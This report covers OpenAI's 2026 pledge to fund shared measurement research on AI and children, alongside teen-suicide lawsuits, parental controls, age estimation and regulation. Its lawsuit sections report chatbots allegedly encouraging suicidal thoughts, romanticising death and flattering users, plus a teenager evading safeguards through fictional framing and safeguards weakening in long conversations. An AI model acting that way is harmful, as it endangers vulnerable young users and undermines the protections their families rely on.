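# OpenAI's $2 million pledge for research on AI and children's safety

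## What OpenAI promised in November 2026

On 12 November 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, pledged $2 million for research on how artificial intelligence affects children. The money is for a network of scientific teams under an international body, the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI (the Coalition). OpenAI wants it to support measurement tools (questionnaires, indicators, tests and protocols) that different research teams can share, so that their results are comparable. Earlier that week the company had signed the Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children (the Charter) at the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation.

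Children and teenagers already use chatbots to do homework, talk about their worries and pass the time. Governments have begun to write rules for this, with little agreed evidence of how it affects them. There are surveys and safety tests of particular products, but the people who designed them mostly worked separately, and their results are rarely consistent. OpenAI presents its pledge as a way to help fill this gap in the evidence.

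### The company, the Forum and the Coalition

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In August 2026 it added a version for minors, as Euronews reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with new safety guardrails* (2026). It is therefore offering to fund research on a group that includes its own users.

Media India Group's *Paris Peace Forum launches AI Coalition for Child Development* (2025) describes the Paris Peace Forum as a non-profit organisation. The organisation's conference has the same name, and the ninth took place on 9 and 10 November 2026 at the Palais de Chaillot in Paris. The French president's office, the Élysée, reports in *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026) that Emmanuel Macron attended a Summit on Childhood there on the second day, about children's protection, health and education in the age of AI.

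France, Spain, the UN children's agency UNICEF and other partners launched the Coalition in Geneva on 7 July 2026, according to UNICEF's *Coalition launched to advance children's rights in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026). UN News' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) lists governments, UN agencies, technology companies, civil society groups, educators and child welfare experts among the Coalition's participants.

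The Paris Peace Forum (2025) announced a similarly named coalition on children and AI in February 2025, co-led with the organisation everyone.ai. That coalition is separate from the one that OpenAI's money is for. In the week of the Forum, OpenAI also signed a second text, the Paris Call for AI Safety, alongside Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. It includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms for AI systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). OpenAI does not connect the Paris Call with the $2 million.

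### The wording of the announcement

OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* has five paragraphs and fewer than 300 words. The company filed it under "Global Affairs", the heading it uses for its dealings with governments. The first paragraph gives the sum, the recipient and the signing of the Charter. OpenAI explains what the money is for in only one sentence, where it describes "shared measurement work", meaning developing tools that researchers can use to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children, and adds that the results should help inform safer products and better policy.

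OpenAI promises that the teams will "retain control over their conclusions" and that their findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive. Both promises directly follow a sentence in which OpenAI says the Charter contains a research programme and safeguards for the programme's independence. OpenAI therefore appears to be reporting the Charter's terms and accepting them as a signatory. It does not mention a separate contract giving the teams the same guarantees, though one may exist. The French presidency had published the Charter two days earlier, under the Coalition's name, as the *Charte d’engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026).

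OpenAI's promise about conclusions covers only the last step of the research. A team can have full control over what it concludes while somebody else chooses the question, the product under study or the age group. The announcement doesn't address those earlier choices, apart from the general reference to safeguards in the Charter.

The promise to publish "negative" results is ambiguous too. To most scientists, a negative result means that a study looked for an effect and did not find it. In ordinary speech, a negative finding about a chatbot is bad news for its maker. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, a news report of 14 November, takes the commitment to include results that identify problems, which is closer to the ordinary sense. OpenAI probably means both, and both are worth having in writing. A funder might prefer to hide bad news from the public,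 and leaving out null results can make the published research misleading. Suppose that twenty teams test whether evening chatbot use shortens teenagers' sleep, when in fact it has no effect. Each team uses the usual statistical threshold, which gives a false positive one time in twenty, so on average one team will find an effect. If only that team publishes, a reader of the journals will believe in a harm that does not exist, and a false benefit can appear in the same way.

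OpenAI does not say who will publish the findings, where, or how soon after a study ends. Publishing them three years later, when the product studied has gone through several new versions, would still keep the promise.

The rest of the announcement is about law. OpenAI repeats its support for legislation on young people's AI safety that has "strong, enforceable protections" and preserves access to tools for learning and creativity. It says such laws should include age-appropriate safeguards by default, tools for parents, regular risk assessments with measures to reduce the risks, and accountability. It looks forward to talks with European policymakers on the EU Kids Act, which is still in development. The company also ties the pledge to the call for global standards it made in June in *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026). OpenAI is therefore offering money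 for evidence while taking a position on the laws that the evidence is supposed to inform. That is not improper, but it is a reason to look closely at who controls the research.

### What a shared measurement tool is

In an invented example, a ministry in one country asks 15-year-olds whether they have ever turned to a chatbot for help with a personal problem, and 48% say yes. A research institute in a second country asks 15-year-olds whether they often feel unable to cope without a chatbot, and 9% say yes. Both publish their figure under the heading "reliance on AI". A newspaper could then report that teenagers in the first country are five times as reliant on AI as those in the second.

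The gap of 39 percentage points could come entirely from the wording of the questions, even if young people in the two countries behave identically. A teenager who did something once, perhaps a year ago and out of curiosity, could truthfully answer yes to the ministry's question but no to the institute's, which covers only strong and frequent feelings.

With a shared tool, both bodies would ask the same age group the same question, with the same answer options and time window, such as the past 30 days. They would also use the same translation procedure, because a word such as "rely" differs in strength between languages. If a wide gap then remained, it would be much better evidence of a real difference between the teenagers, though it wouldn't explain that difference. Agreeing on a question also wouldn't prove that it measures reliance, which researchers call validity.

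Besides questionnaires, the tools might include a shared test, with a fixed set of messages, written as a 14-year-old might write them, that every team sends to every chatbot under study and scores by the same rules. A shared protocol might set out how to recruit families and obtain consent. OpenAI speaks of opportunities as well as risks, so the tools should also be able to measure benefits, such as whether a pupil who has worked through an algebra problem with a chatbot can solve the next one alone. OpenAI does not say how much of the effort should go to risks and how much to opportunities.

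### Who counts as a child

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, on which the Coalition's members base their work, defines a child as a person under 18, unless the law of the country sets adulthood earlier. OpenAI's product categories are narrower. ChatGPT for Teens is for users aged 13 to 17, and "teen user" refers to the same age range in connection with ChatGPT. OpenAI also uses this range for a separate $5 million research programme, which it announced on 8 September in *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026).

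In the November announcement, OpenAI refers to "children", "young people" and "youth" without giving ages. The age range affects which research tools will work. A seven-year-old with a talking toy and a twelve-year-old on a parent's account are both children under the Convention, and both fall outside the teen product. A written questionnaire that suits a 16-year-old is of little use with a child who has just learned to read, so researchers would have to rely on observation, interviews or parents' reports for the younger child. If the network's teams build their instruments for ages 13 to 17 because most users and most existing data are in that range, they will leave the years before 13, about two thirds of childhood, unmeasured.

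"Young people" can also include adults. The Paris Peace Forum's *Protecting Children in the Age of AI* (2026) opens with the figure that nearly two in three young Europeans already use generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request. Readers can't treat that as a figure about children without knowing how many of those young Europeans were over 18.

### What OpenAI left unstated

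OpenAI's announcement uses the words "committed" and "pledges" for the $2 million, and nothing in it shows that any of the money has been paid. A paid grant has a named recipient, a record of the transfer and usually a signed agreement with dates and a plan of work. OpenAI was more specific in an earlier round of youth-safety support, when it named organisations and purposes. These included the Italian charity Telefono Azzurro, for a mental health and digital wellbeing platform for teenagers, and the UN crime and justice research institute's centre for AI and robotics, for teaching AI literacy in schools.

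This time the recipient is "the scientific research network", and OpenAI doesn't name any of the teams in it. Outsiders therefore can't check the researchers' expertise, which countries and languages they cover, or whether they already take money from AI companies.

It is also unclear who will hold and distribute the money. OpenAI does not name a fund-holder, and leaves the organisation of the research to the Charter, which has an annex on the subject. In July, UNICEF described the Coalition as a platform for collaboration, knowledge sharing and implementation, and did not mention a research network or a fund. Such a platform may have no bank account. Some institution has to receive the $2 million, perhaps a university, a foundation or a UN agency, and it will have some say over which proposals succeed.

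Under the announcement, two teams could spend the $2 million in a single year, or ten teams could share it over five years. Two teams would have $1 million each, enough for a serious survey in several countries. Ten teams would each have $40,000 a year, less than the salary of one postdoctoral researcher in the United States. That would pay for meetings, translation and some pilot work, but hardly for following the same children over time, which researchers would need to do to see how an effect develops.

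OpenAI does not say which tools should come first either. A common questionnaire on chatbot use is fairly cheap, and a team could have a first version within months. Tools for measuring slower effects, such as those on learning or friendships, take years to develop and check. Since $2 million may not cover every tool, the order is likely to determine which ones get built.

OpenAI offers money but does not mention data, and this last omission may be the most important for the science. The company can see how long teen accounts stay active, at what hours, and how conversations run. Outside researchers can ask teenagers to remember these things or to hand over copies of their chats, but both methods have known weaknesses. To check their questionnaires against actual behaviour, researchers would need access to usage records, under proper privacy protection, as well as funding. There are good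 reasons to be cautious about sharing minors' conversations, and OpenAI may intend to settle the matter later with the network, but it does not commit either way in the announcement.

EconoTimes reported several of these gaps within two days. It noted that OpenAI gave no research timetable, study population or data collection period, named no individual teams and did not say how it would divide the funding. It also noted that the announcement concerned future research and presented no completed studies.

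News searches up to early December 2026 found no later disclosure by OpenAI, the Coalition or anyone else about the $2 million. OpenAI's next post on child safety, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, came out on 16 November and introduced a tool for detecting child sexual abuse material, which is separate work. Three weeks is a short time in research funding, and the parties may have signed an agreement without announcing it. The public record of the pledge so far consists of OpenAI's text, the Charter it signed and a little press coverage.

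## Deaths, lawsuits and the first protections for teenagers, 2025 to spring 2026

Before OpenAI paid for research on children, bereaved parents had sued chatbot companies. In the earliest of these cases, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Character.AI's app lets users talk with invented characters. Garcia also sued Google and Character.AI's two founders.

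In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, protected what the chatbot wrote, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). She treated the app as a product for claims about its defects but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, according to the ruling as quoted in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Under American strict liability law, the maker of a defective product can owe damages even if it took reasonable care, so families have less to prove if a court treats a chatbot as a product.

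At that stage the judge was only deciding whether the case could proceed, so she assumed the family's factual claims were true. Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google reportedly agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on undisclosed terms. The settlement meant no jury would decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

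### The Raine family's suit

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16. He started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by the end of the year. His parents allege that it encouraged those thoughts, gave him information about methods and isolated him from the people close to him.

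The parents also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). The family's law firm, Edelson, says OpenAI dropped a rule that made ChatGPT refuse any discussion of suicide shortly before it released GPT-4o, the model Adam used. OpenAI disputes that it is responsible for the death.

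The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, reports in its *Litigation Case Study* that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. The figure may be damning, but a chatbot that keeps urging someone to call a suicide hotline also keeps mentioning suicide, so a reader would need to know what the messages said before drawing a conclusion from the count.

In its full answer in court on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had got around its warnings by presenting his questions as fiction and had broken its terms of use.

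Much of this and much of what the parents allege could both be true. A chatbot can refer someone to a helpline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between. An earlier history of suicidal thoughts does not rule out that the conversations made things worse, but it makes the chatbot's effect much harder to isolate, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same boy without the chatbot.

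Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in California in November 2025. Only two of the first eight cases concerned minors, Adam Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers' motion in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The lawyers object to several design choices: a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, constant availability, and sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that is wrong or harmful.

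On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court grouped twelve cases into one coordinated proceeding (*Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused all twelve cases until a new judge took over, which delayed the Raine case after its first five months.

By 1 December 2026 the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability. The proceeding has therefore not yet produced a finding on whether ChatGPT contributed to Adam Raine's death.

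One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He had begun using ChatGPT in 2023, at 13 or younger, partly for schoolwork. His father alleges that it romanticised death and continued the conversation after Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts. By then OpenAI had introduced parental controls and a system for estimating users' ages. The father told The San Francisco Focal that the family had never worried about the technology. Parental controls are little use to families who see no danger, because a parent has to switch them on.

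### Why safeguards can weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement on how ChatGPT handles people in distress. The company said its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its own rules.

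OpenAI was admitting a weakness in the product in general. It did not name Adam Raine or concede that the weakness had played a part in his death, but the weakness could explain how both the hundred referrals and the harmful answers occurred.

OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail, but the way language models work suggests several. A model generates each reply from the company's instructions, the user's messages and its own earlier answers, without checking it against a separate rulebook. Its safe behaviour comes largely from training on example conversations. If most of those are short, a conversation of several hundred messages is unlike most of what the model was trained on.

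The company's instructions also become a smaller part of the text as the conversation grows. Instructions of 500 words make up half of a 1,000-word text but only 1% of a 50,000-word one. Models don't weigh text simply by length, but a longer text contains far more besides the instructions that can influence the reply. Models also tend to continue patterns in the text. After weeks of replies that sound like a sympathetic friend who agrees with everything, a model is more likely to write another than to suddenly refuse.

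Gradual changes in a conversation add to the difficulty. A teenager might move from a school essay to a fictional character's feelings and then to his own, without any single message looking alarming. If the conversation becomes too long for the model to process at once, its input may no longer include the message in which he first said he was in danger.

As a second safeguard, OpenAI used classifiers, separate programs that score content for danger and can block it. It acknowledged in the same statement that these had sometimes let through content they should have blocked, usually because they scored its severity too low.

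In October 2025 OpenAI said an updated model gave acceptable responses in 91% of its suicide-related tests, up from 77%, and was more than 95% reliable in long conversations, according to The Decoder. In May 2026 it announced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones for a limited time. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that the updates released with them improved safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm by 50%.

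A score above 95% cannot rise by half, so OpenAI must have used a harder test in May or started from a model that did worse. Without the starting score, readers can't tell how safe the new version is. A 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60%, which leaves four in ten responses unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, which leaves one in ten. OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself. Outside researchers with their own fixed test could track the product across versions, which is one practical use for the tools OpenAI has now offered to fund.

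### Parental controls and alerts

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* to introduce parental controls within a month. It also planned to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering.

OpenAI released the parental controls at the end of September 2025. A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then switch off features such as ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, but can't read the teenager's conversations. Switching off memory addresses one of the design complaints in the lawsuits because it leaves the chatbot with less personal detail to draw on.

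Alerts are the exception to that privacy. If OpenAI's system detects signs that a teenager may be in acute distress, a small trained team reviews the case, and the company contacts the parent if the team agrees it looks serious. OpenAI accepted that some alerts would be false alarms and said it preferred those to staying silent.

An alert helps only if the teenager is using a linked account, the system recognises the distress, the reviewers judge it correctly and the parent responds well. The first condition probably excludes many of the teenagers at greatest risk, such as those who hide their chatbot use or whose parents take little interest in it. The last can fail when the distress comes from home. A teenager who knows about the alerts may also stop confiding in the chatbot, which would be good if they talked to a friend or a doctor instead, but bad if they talked to nobody or moved to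 a chatbot with weaker protections.

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement from families" with the controls. It did not say how many families had linked their accounts, how many alerts had gone out, or how many alerts had turned out to be justified. Outsiders would need these figures to judge whether the system works.

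### Estimating who is under 18

Protections for teenagers only work if the company knows which users are teenagers. Teenagers can enter a false date of birth, so OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would estimate users' ages. It began introducing the system widely in January 2026.

The method, which the company calls age prediction, uses signals that include how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, patterns of use over time and the age the user gave. None of these proves a user's age. A teacher may ask about school algebra every afternoon, and a teenager may use an account that a parent opened years ago. The system has to combine the signals into an estimate and then apply a cut-off.

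When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it applies the teenage protections. These reduce exposure to graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm, among other things. Adults wrongly classified as minors can get the full version back by proving their age, for instance with a selfie sent to an outside verification company. The protections also apply to suspected minors whatever birth date they have entered, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026), which covers the separate teenage version that followed in August.

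The system can make two kinds of error. An adult wrongly classified as a teenager loses access to some material and may have to hand over a photograph or an identity document, which is usually an annoyance but is serious for someone with reason to stay anonymous. A teenager wrongly classified as an adult gets the adult version, perhaps without anyone noticing. OpenAI defaults to the teenage version, accepting more errors of the first kind to have fewer of the second.

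Suppose a service has 100,000 teenage users and 900,000 adult users, and the system misclassifies 5% of each group. In this invented example, it would treat 5,000 teenagers as adults and 45,000 adults as teenagers. The teenage version would then have 95,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults, so almost a third of its users would be adults. The share is this high despite the system's 95% accuracy because the service has nine times as many adults as teenagers.

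Suppose the company then moves the cut-off to catch more teenagers, so that it misses only 2% of them but misplaces 12% of adults.

| | Errors of 5% in both groups | Stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers treated as adults | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Adults treated as teenagers | 45,000 | 108,000 |
| Adults' share of the teenage version | 32% | 52% |

The stricter setting protects 3,000 more teenagers and inconveniences 63,000 more adults. That may be a good trade, but choosing the setting is a judgement about values as well as a technical decision. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the first set of assumptions applied to 900 million people, the system would treat 4.5 million teenagers as adults.

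The errors are also likely to cluster around age 18, because a 17-year-old probably uses ChatGPT much as a 19-year-old does. A selfie is a poor way to tell those two ages apart too. The errors would carry over to research that uses the company's age labels to study teenagers. In the example, nearly a third of the sample would be adults.

### Regulators, lawmakers and attorneys general

American officials began to act in the weeks around the Raine suit. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on young people. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, so they did not accuse anyone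 of breaking the law. The Raines and Megan Garcia testified before Congress later that month.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had unusual influence over OpenAI because it needed them not to oppose its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. They wrote to the company in September 2025 about the deaths and the safety of young users. In October they let the restructuring go ahead after OpenAI agreed to conditions that included safety commitments.

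That same month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243, a chatbot bill that has been in force since January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. Newsom vetoed a second bill, AB 1064, which would have kept companion chatbots from minors if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He said it might amount to a ban on minors using such tools. His worry had some basis, because a developer could not easily show that a chatbot will never do something, but the bill's supporters thought companies should bear the burden of proof.

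OpenAI then began sponsoring legislation. It and Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns on children and media, had drafted rival proposals for California's November 2026 ballot. In January 2026 they merged them into one that called for age estimation, parental controls and independent safety audits. OpenAI was already building the first two. Requiring them by law may be good policy, but it would also demand little more of OpenAI and would bind competitors that were not building them.

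The Child Safety Blueprint that OpenAI published on 8 April 2026 deals with a different problem, the sexual exploitation of children. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* calls for laws against AI-generated abuse images, better reporting to investigators and safeguards built into AI systems. The blueprint does not cover whether ordinary chatbot use affects a child's learning, friendships or mood. The campaign group Fairplay criticised it the same day for failing to address "a whole range of harms" (*Statement on OpenAI Child Safety Blueprint*, 2026).

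States still sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and in September a federal judge sent the case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida claimed that minors were becoming addicted to a tool with "no parental oversight". OpenAI had offered parental controls for months, but they do nothing until a family links its accounts.

On 14 October the attorneys general of eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main allegation is that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. A proposed class action filed the day before, on behalf of a mother and her two children, also concerns children's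 data.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

The states' legal claims differ from the families'. The Raines have to connect ChatGPT to one boy's death, while a state suing over misleading claims can concentrate on what the company told the public and what it knew at the time. Evidence about how chatbots affect young people in general would matter a great deal to the states' argument, and OpenAI was facing nine such state suits when it pledged money for that research.

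## Calls for common standards and OpenAI's own research grants, June to October 2026

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a proposal asking governments to create an international institute for young people's AI safety. Florida sued the company the same month. About two weeks after the proposal, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Évian, France. France chaired the group that year and had put children's online safety on the agenda.

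### The proposed institute

The institute would help governments, researchers, campaigners and companies share evidence, and would turn it into guidance and higher standards. OpenAI argued that the work needed a permanent body because a summit ends after a few days. The company had no strong preference about who ran the institute. Governments could found a new international one, or they could give a national AI institute a mandate to also serve other countries. A national institute could probably start sooner because it would already have staff and a budget, but it would answer to a single government.

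OpenAI did not propose that the institute should test chatbots, approve them or punish their makers. It left oversight and enforcement to national laws.

OpenAI said it would welcome working with France, the other G7 governments and outside partners, but it named no sum of money and promised no data. It also listed projects that the institute could build on. One was Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, which receives support from OpenAI's non-profit arm, the OpenAI Foundation. Common Sense Media had merged its Californian ballot proposal with OpenAI's in January. Another was Estonia's introduction of ChatGPT in schools, which OpenAI is studying with Stanford and Estonian researchers. OpenAI's stake in both projects doesn't make the research poor, but an institute that built on them would start with evidence that OpenAI had helped to pay for or produce.

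OpenAI also set out nine principles for any agreement on youth safety. Several match what it was already doing, such as estimating users' ages, applying protections by default when the age is uncertain and giving parents controls. Others go further and would require companies to assess risks and benefits for young people every year, publish their safety policies, stop selling minors' personal information and submit to independent audits.

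Common standards matter most for the audits. OpenAI wants them to be "interoperable" across jurisdictions, so that an audit done in France, for instance, could also count in Canada. Auditors in both countries would need to use the same measures, or they could reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

### What the G7 did with the idea

The G7's digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, four days before OpenAI's post. They agreed to recognise a set of principles for protecting children online, including age verification, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). OpenAI's post was therefore not necessarily the reason the G7 leaders later asked for some of the same things.

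*Campaigners urge G7 chiefs to protect children from AI risks* (AFP, in Citizen Digital, 2026) covers an event on young people's wellbeing that OpenAI held in Paris on 15 June. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued at the event that "You can't do literacy by banning books" and that children need to learn how to use AI. Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for AI, said governments should get companies to evaluate their models before children use them. Lehane's comparison is a reasonable objection to keeping teenagers off chatbots altogether. It is weaker against Chappaz's proposal, because testing a model before release doesn't ban it and because a chatbot, unlike a book, adapts its text to the reader.

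The G7 leaders published their *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026) on 17 June. They committed to "fostering a research and scientific ecosystem" that could study the benefits and difficulties of digital services for minors, but did not mention an institute. They also endorsed data sharing, impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing how AI models affect minors' safety. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea supported the call.

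The leaders' commitment to an "ecosystem" was much weaker than the one OpenAI had asked for, because an ecosystem has no director, budget or office. They did not say who would carry out the evaluations or write the common standards. The only deadline they set was for their ministers to assess progress by the end of 2026. They were also writing about digital services in general, including recommendation systems and recruitment by extremists. They asked chatbot providers for default safety settings, parental controls and ways of checking age, all of which OpenAI already had in some form.

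Still, the call gave governments a shared aim that the pledge closely fits. Five months later, OpenAI offered to fund common measures, but without the data sharing the leaders had also called for.

### The Coalition's founding in Geneva

France, Spain and Kenya chaired the Coalition's launch on 7 July at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting in Geneva. Six UN bodies were founding members: UNICEF, the human rights office, the education and culture agency UNESCO, the telecommunications agency ITU, the office for digital technologies and the communications department.

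The number of countries depends on the source. UN News lists 17. Nine are in the European Union (France, Spain, Italy, the Netherlands, Austria, Luxembourg, Bulgaria, Estonia and the Czech Republic), and the others are Canada, Brazil, El Salvador, Kenya, Morocco, Japan, South Korea and Indonesia. The French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026) adds Malta, which makes 18. UNICEF also gives 17 but counts Sweden and the European Union among the supporters. Sweden spoke in favour of the Coalition at the launch, so UNICEF may have counted supporters while the others counted members.

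Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States are on neither list, although all three had joined the G7 call three weeks earlier. The American absence matters most because OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are all American companies. The Coalition can collect evidence about their products without the US government, but its members have little power over how the companies design them in the United States.

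It is less clear which companies took part, because UN News, UNICEF and the French ministry do not name any. The Paris Peace Forum (2025) named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Hugging Face among the companies in the separate coalition of February 2025, but OpenAI's membership of that older group is no evidence that it helped to found the Coalition.

The Coalition's members said they would promote safe AI that respects children's rights, coordinate the work of governments, companies and civil society, and share evidence and good practice. They also committed to giving children a say in how companies design AI systems and how governments oversee them. They treat this as a legal duty because the Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for an "AI Child Safety Pledge" the day before, and the French ministry said the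 Coalition would take it up.

UNICEF reported plans for practical guidance, shared lessons and support for governments after the launch, with the next Global Dialogue in 2027 as a chance to continue the work. None of the three accounts mentions new research. Sharing evidence helps only if the evidence is good, and many questions about children and chatbots were still open. Kaan Cetinturk, UNICEF's chief information officer, said at the launch that a generation was growing up "inside a global experiment". Unlike a real experiment, it has no comparison group and no one recording the results.

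The research network that OpenAI's pledge supports therefore probably took shape between July and November. France may have reorganised the project in the meantime. On 17 September its government announced an international coalition to protect minors from harmful AI content, including emotional dependence and sexual image manipulation, according to ABC Color's *Francia encabeza una iniciativa internacional para hacer que la IA sea segura* (2026). In Geneva, Chappaz had named emotional dependence and inappropriate content as risks, so this may have been the same Coalition at a later stage.

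### What children's rights groups asked for

Children's rights groups wanted governments to do more than exchange evidence. On 6 July, the day before the Coalition's launch, a large group of organisations including Save the Children and Amnesty International published a joint statement coordinated by 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online.

Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026) reports more than 50 organisations and experts as signatories. Euronews' *International group calls for AI safety measures for children* (2026) reports more than 100 groups, and 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit* reports more than 120 organisations and experts. More groups probably signed as the week went on, and some of the totals include individuals.

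The signatories argued that commercial incentives too often come before children's best interests. Governments had plenty of principles already, they said, and now had to act on them. The full text is in CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, which the Child Rights International Network published. The groups asked governments for laws that would:

- make companies show that a system affecting children is safe and respects their rights before they bring it to market, which the groups call pre-certification;
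- ban design that exploits children's vulnerabilities, including human-like chatbots, until companies can demonstrate respect for children's rights and safety;
- hold companies accountable when their products infringe children's rights;
- end unlawful digital surveillance, particularly in shops and online services, schools and care;
- hold companies to technical standards and industry codes throughout a system's life;
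- close loopholes that leave children with weaker protection in some countries or from some kinds of AI;
- oblige companies to explain their terms of service in a way children can understand;
- give children and their parents prompt remedies when something goes wrong;
- let children take part safely in the design and governance of AI;
- teach children what AI can and cannot do, and how companies profit from it, with support for teachers and parents.

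Under the ban on exploitation, the groups also included limits on using children's images, voices and school data to train AI systems.

OpenAI would accept much of this. In June it had also written that responsibility should not fall mainly on parents, and it wanted protections by default and outside checks. It disagrees with the groups mainly about what should happen while evidence is missing. Under pre-certification, a company must keep its chatbot from 14-year-olds until it can show that it is safe for them, even if nobody can yet measure the relevant effects well. Under OpenAI's principles, the company can offer the chatbot in the meantime with safeguards, assess the risks every year and correct any problems it finds.

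Guterres supported testing before release, and 5Rights quotes his comparison with a medicine, which does not reach a child "until it is proven safe". The comparison is fair on the burden of proof but harder to apply in practice. A drug stays the same after approval, while OpenAI changes its models several times a year, and a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new approval. Drug regulators also have established ways to define and count side effects, whereas a chatbot regulator would need a passing threshold for something like emotional dependence. The shared tools that OpenAI has offered to fund could help to provide one, and would be useful to the groups' case as well as the company's.

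Save the Children also reported on a consultation of more than 1,100 children in 49 countries, organised by the UN human rights office, 5Rights and others. The children's most common worry about AI, named by 68%, was that algorithms spread false information, and they thought AI companies had the greatest responsibility for safety. The consultation averaged only about 22 children per country, so it is better evidence of what concerned those children than of what children generally think.

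5Rights called the Coalition a direct result of its campaign, while the French ministry traced it to France's presidency of the G7. Both may have contributed. The Coalition's members agreed to promote safe systems and exchange good practice, but their published commitments did not include the campaign's central demand, a rule that companies must prove safety first.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, six weeks after the Geneva meeting. Axios predicted in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it would revive the debate about whether teenagers should use chatbots at all. OpenAI assumed that they should, but with a different product from the one adults get.

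OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that it automatically places users in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its age prediction system estimates that they are under 18. A ten-year-old whom the system recognises as a minor would presumably also get this version, which OpenAI designed for older children.

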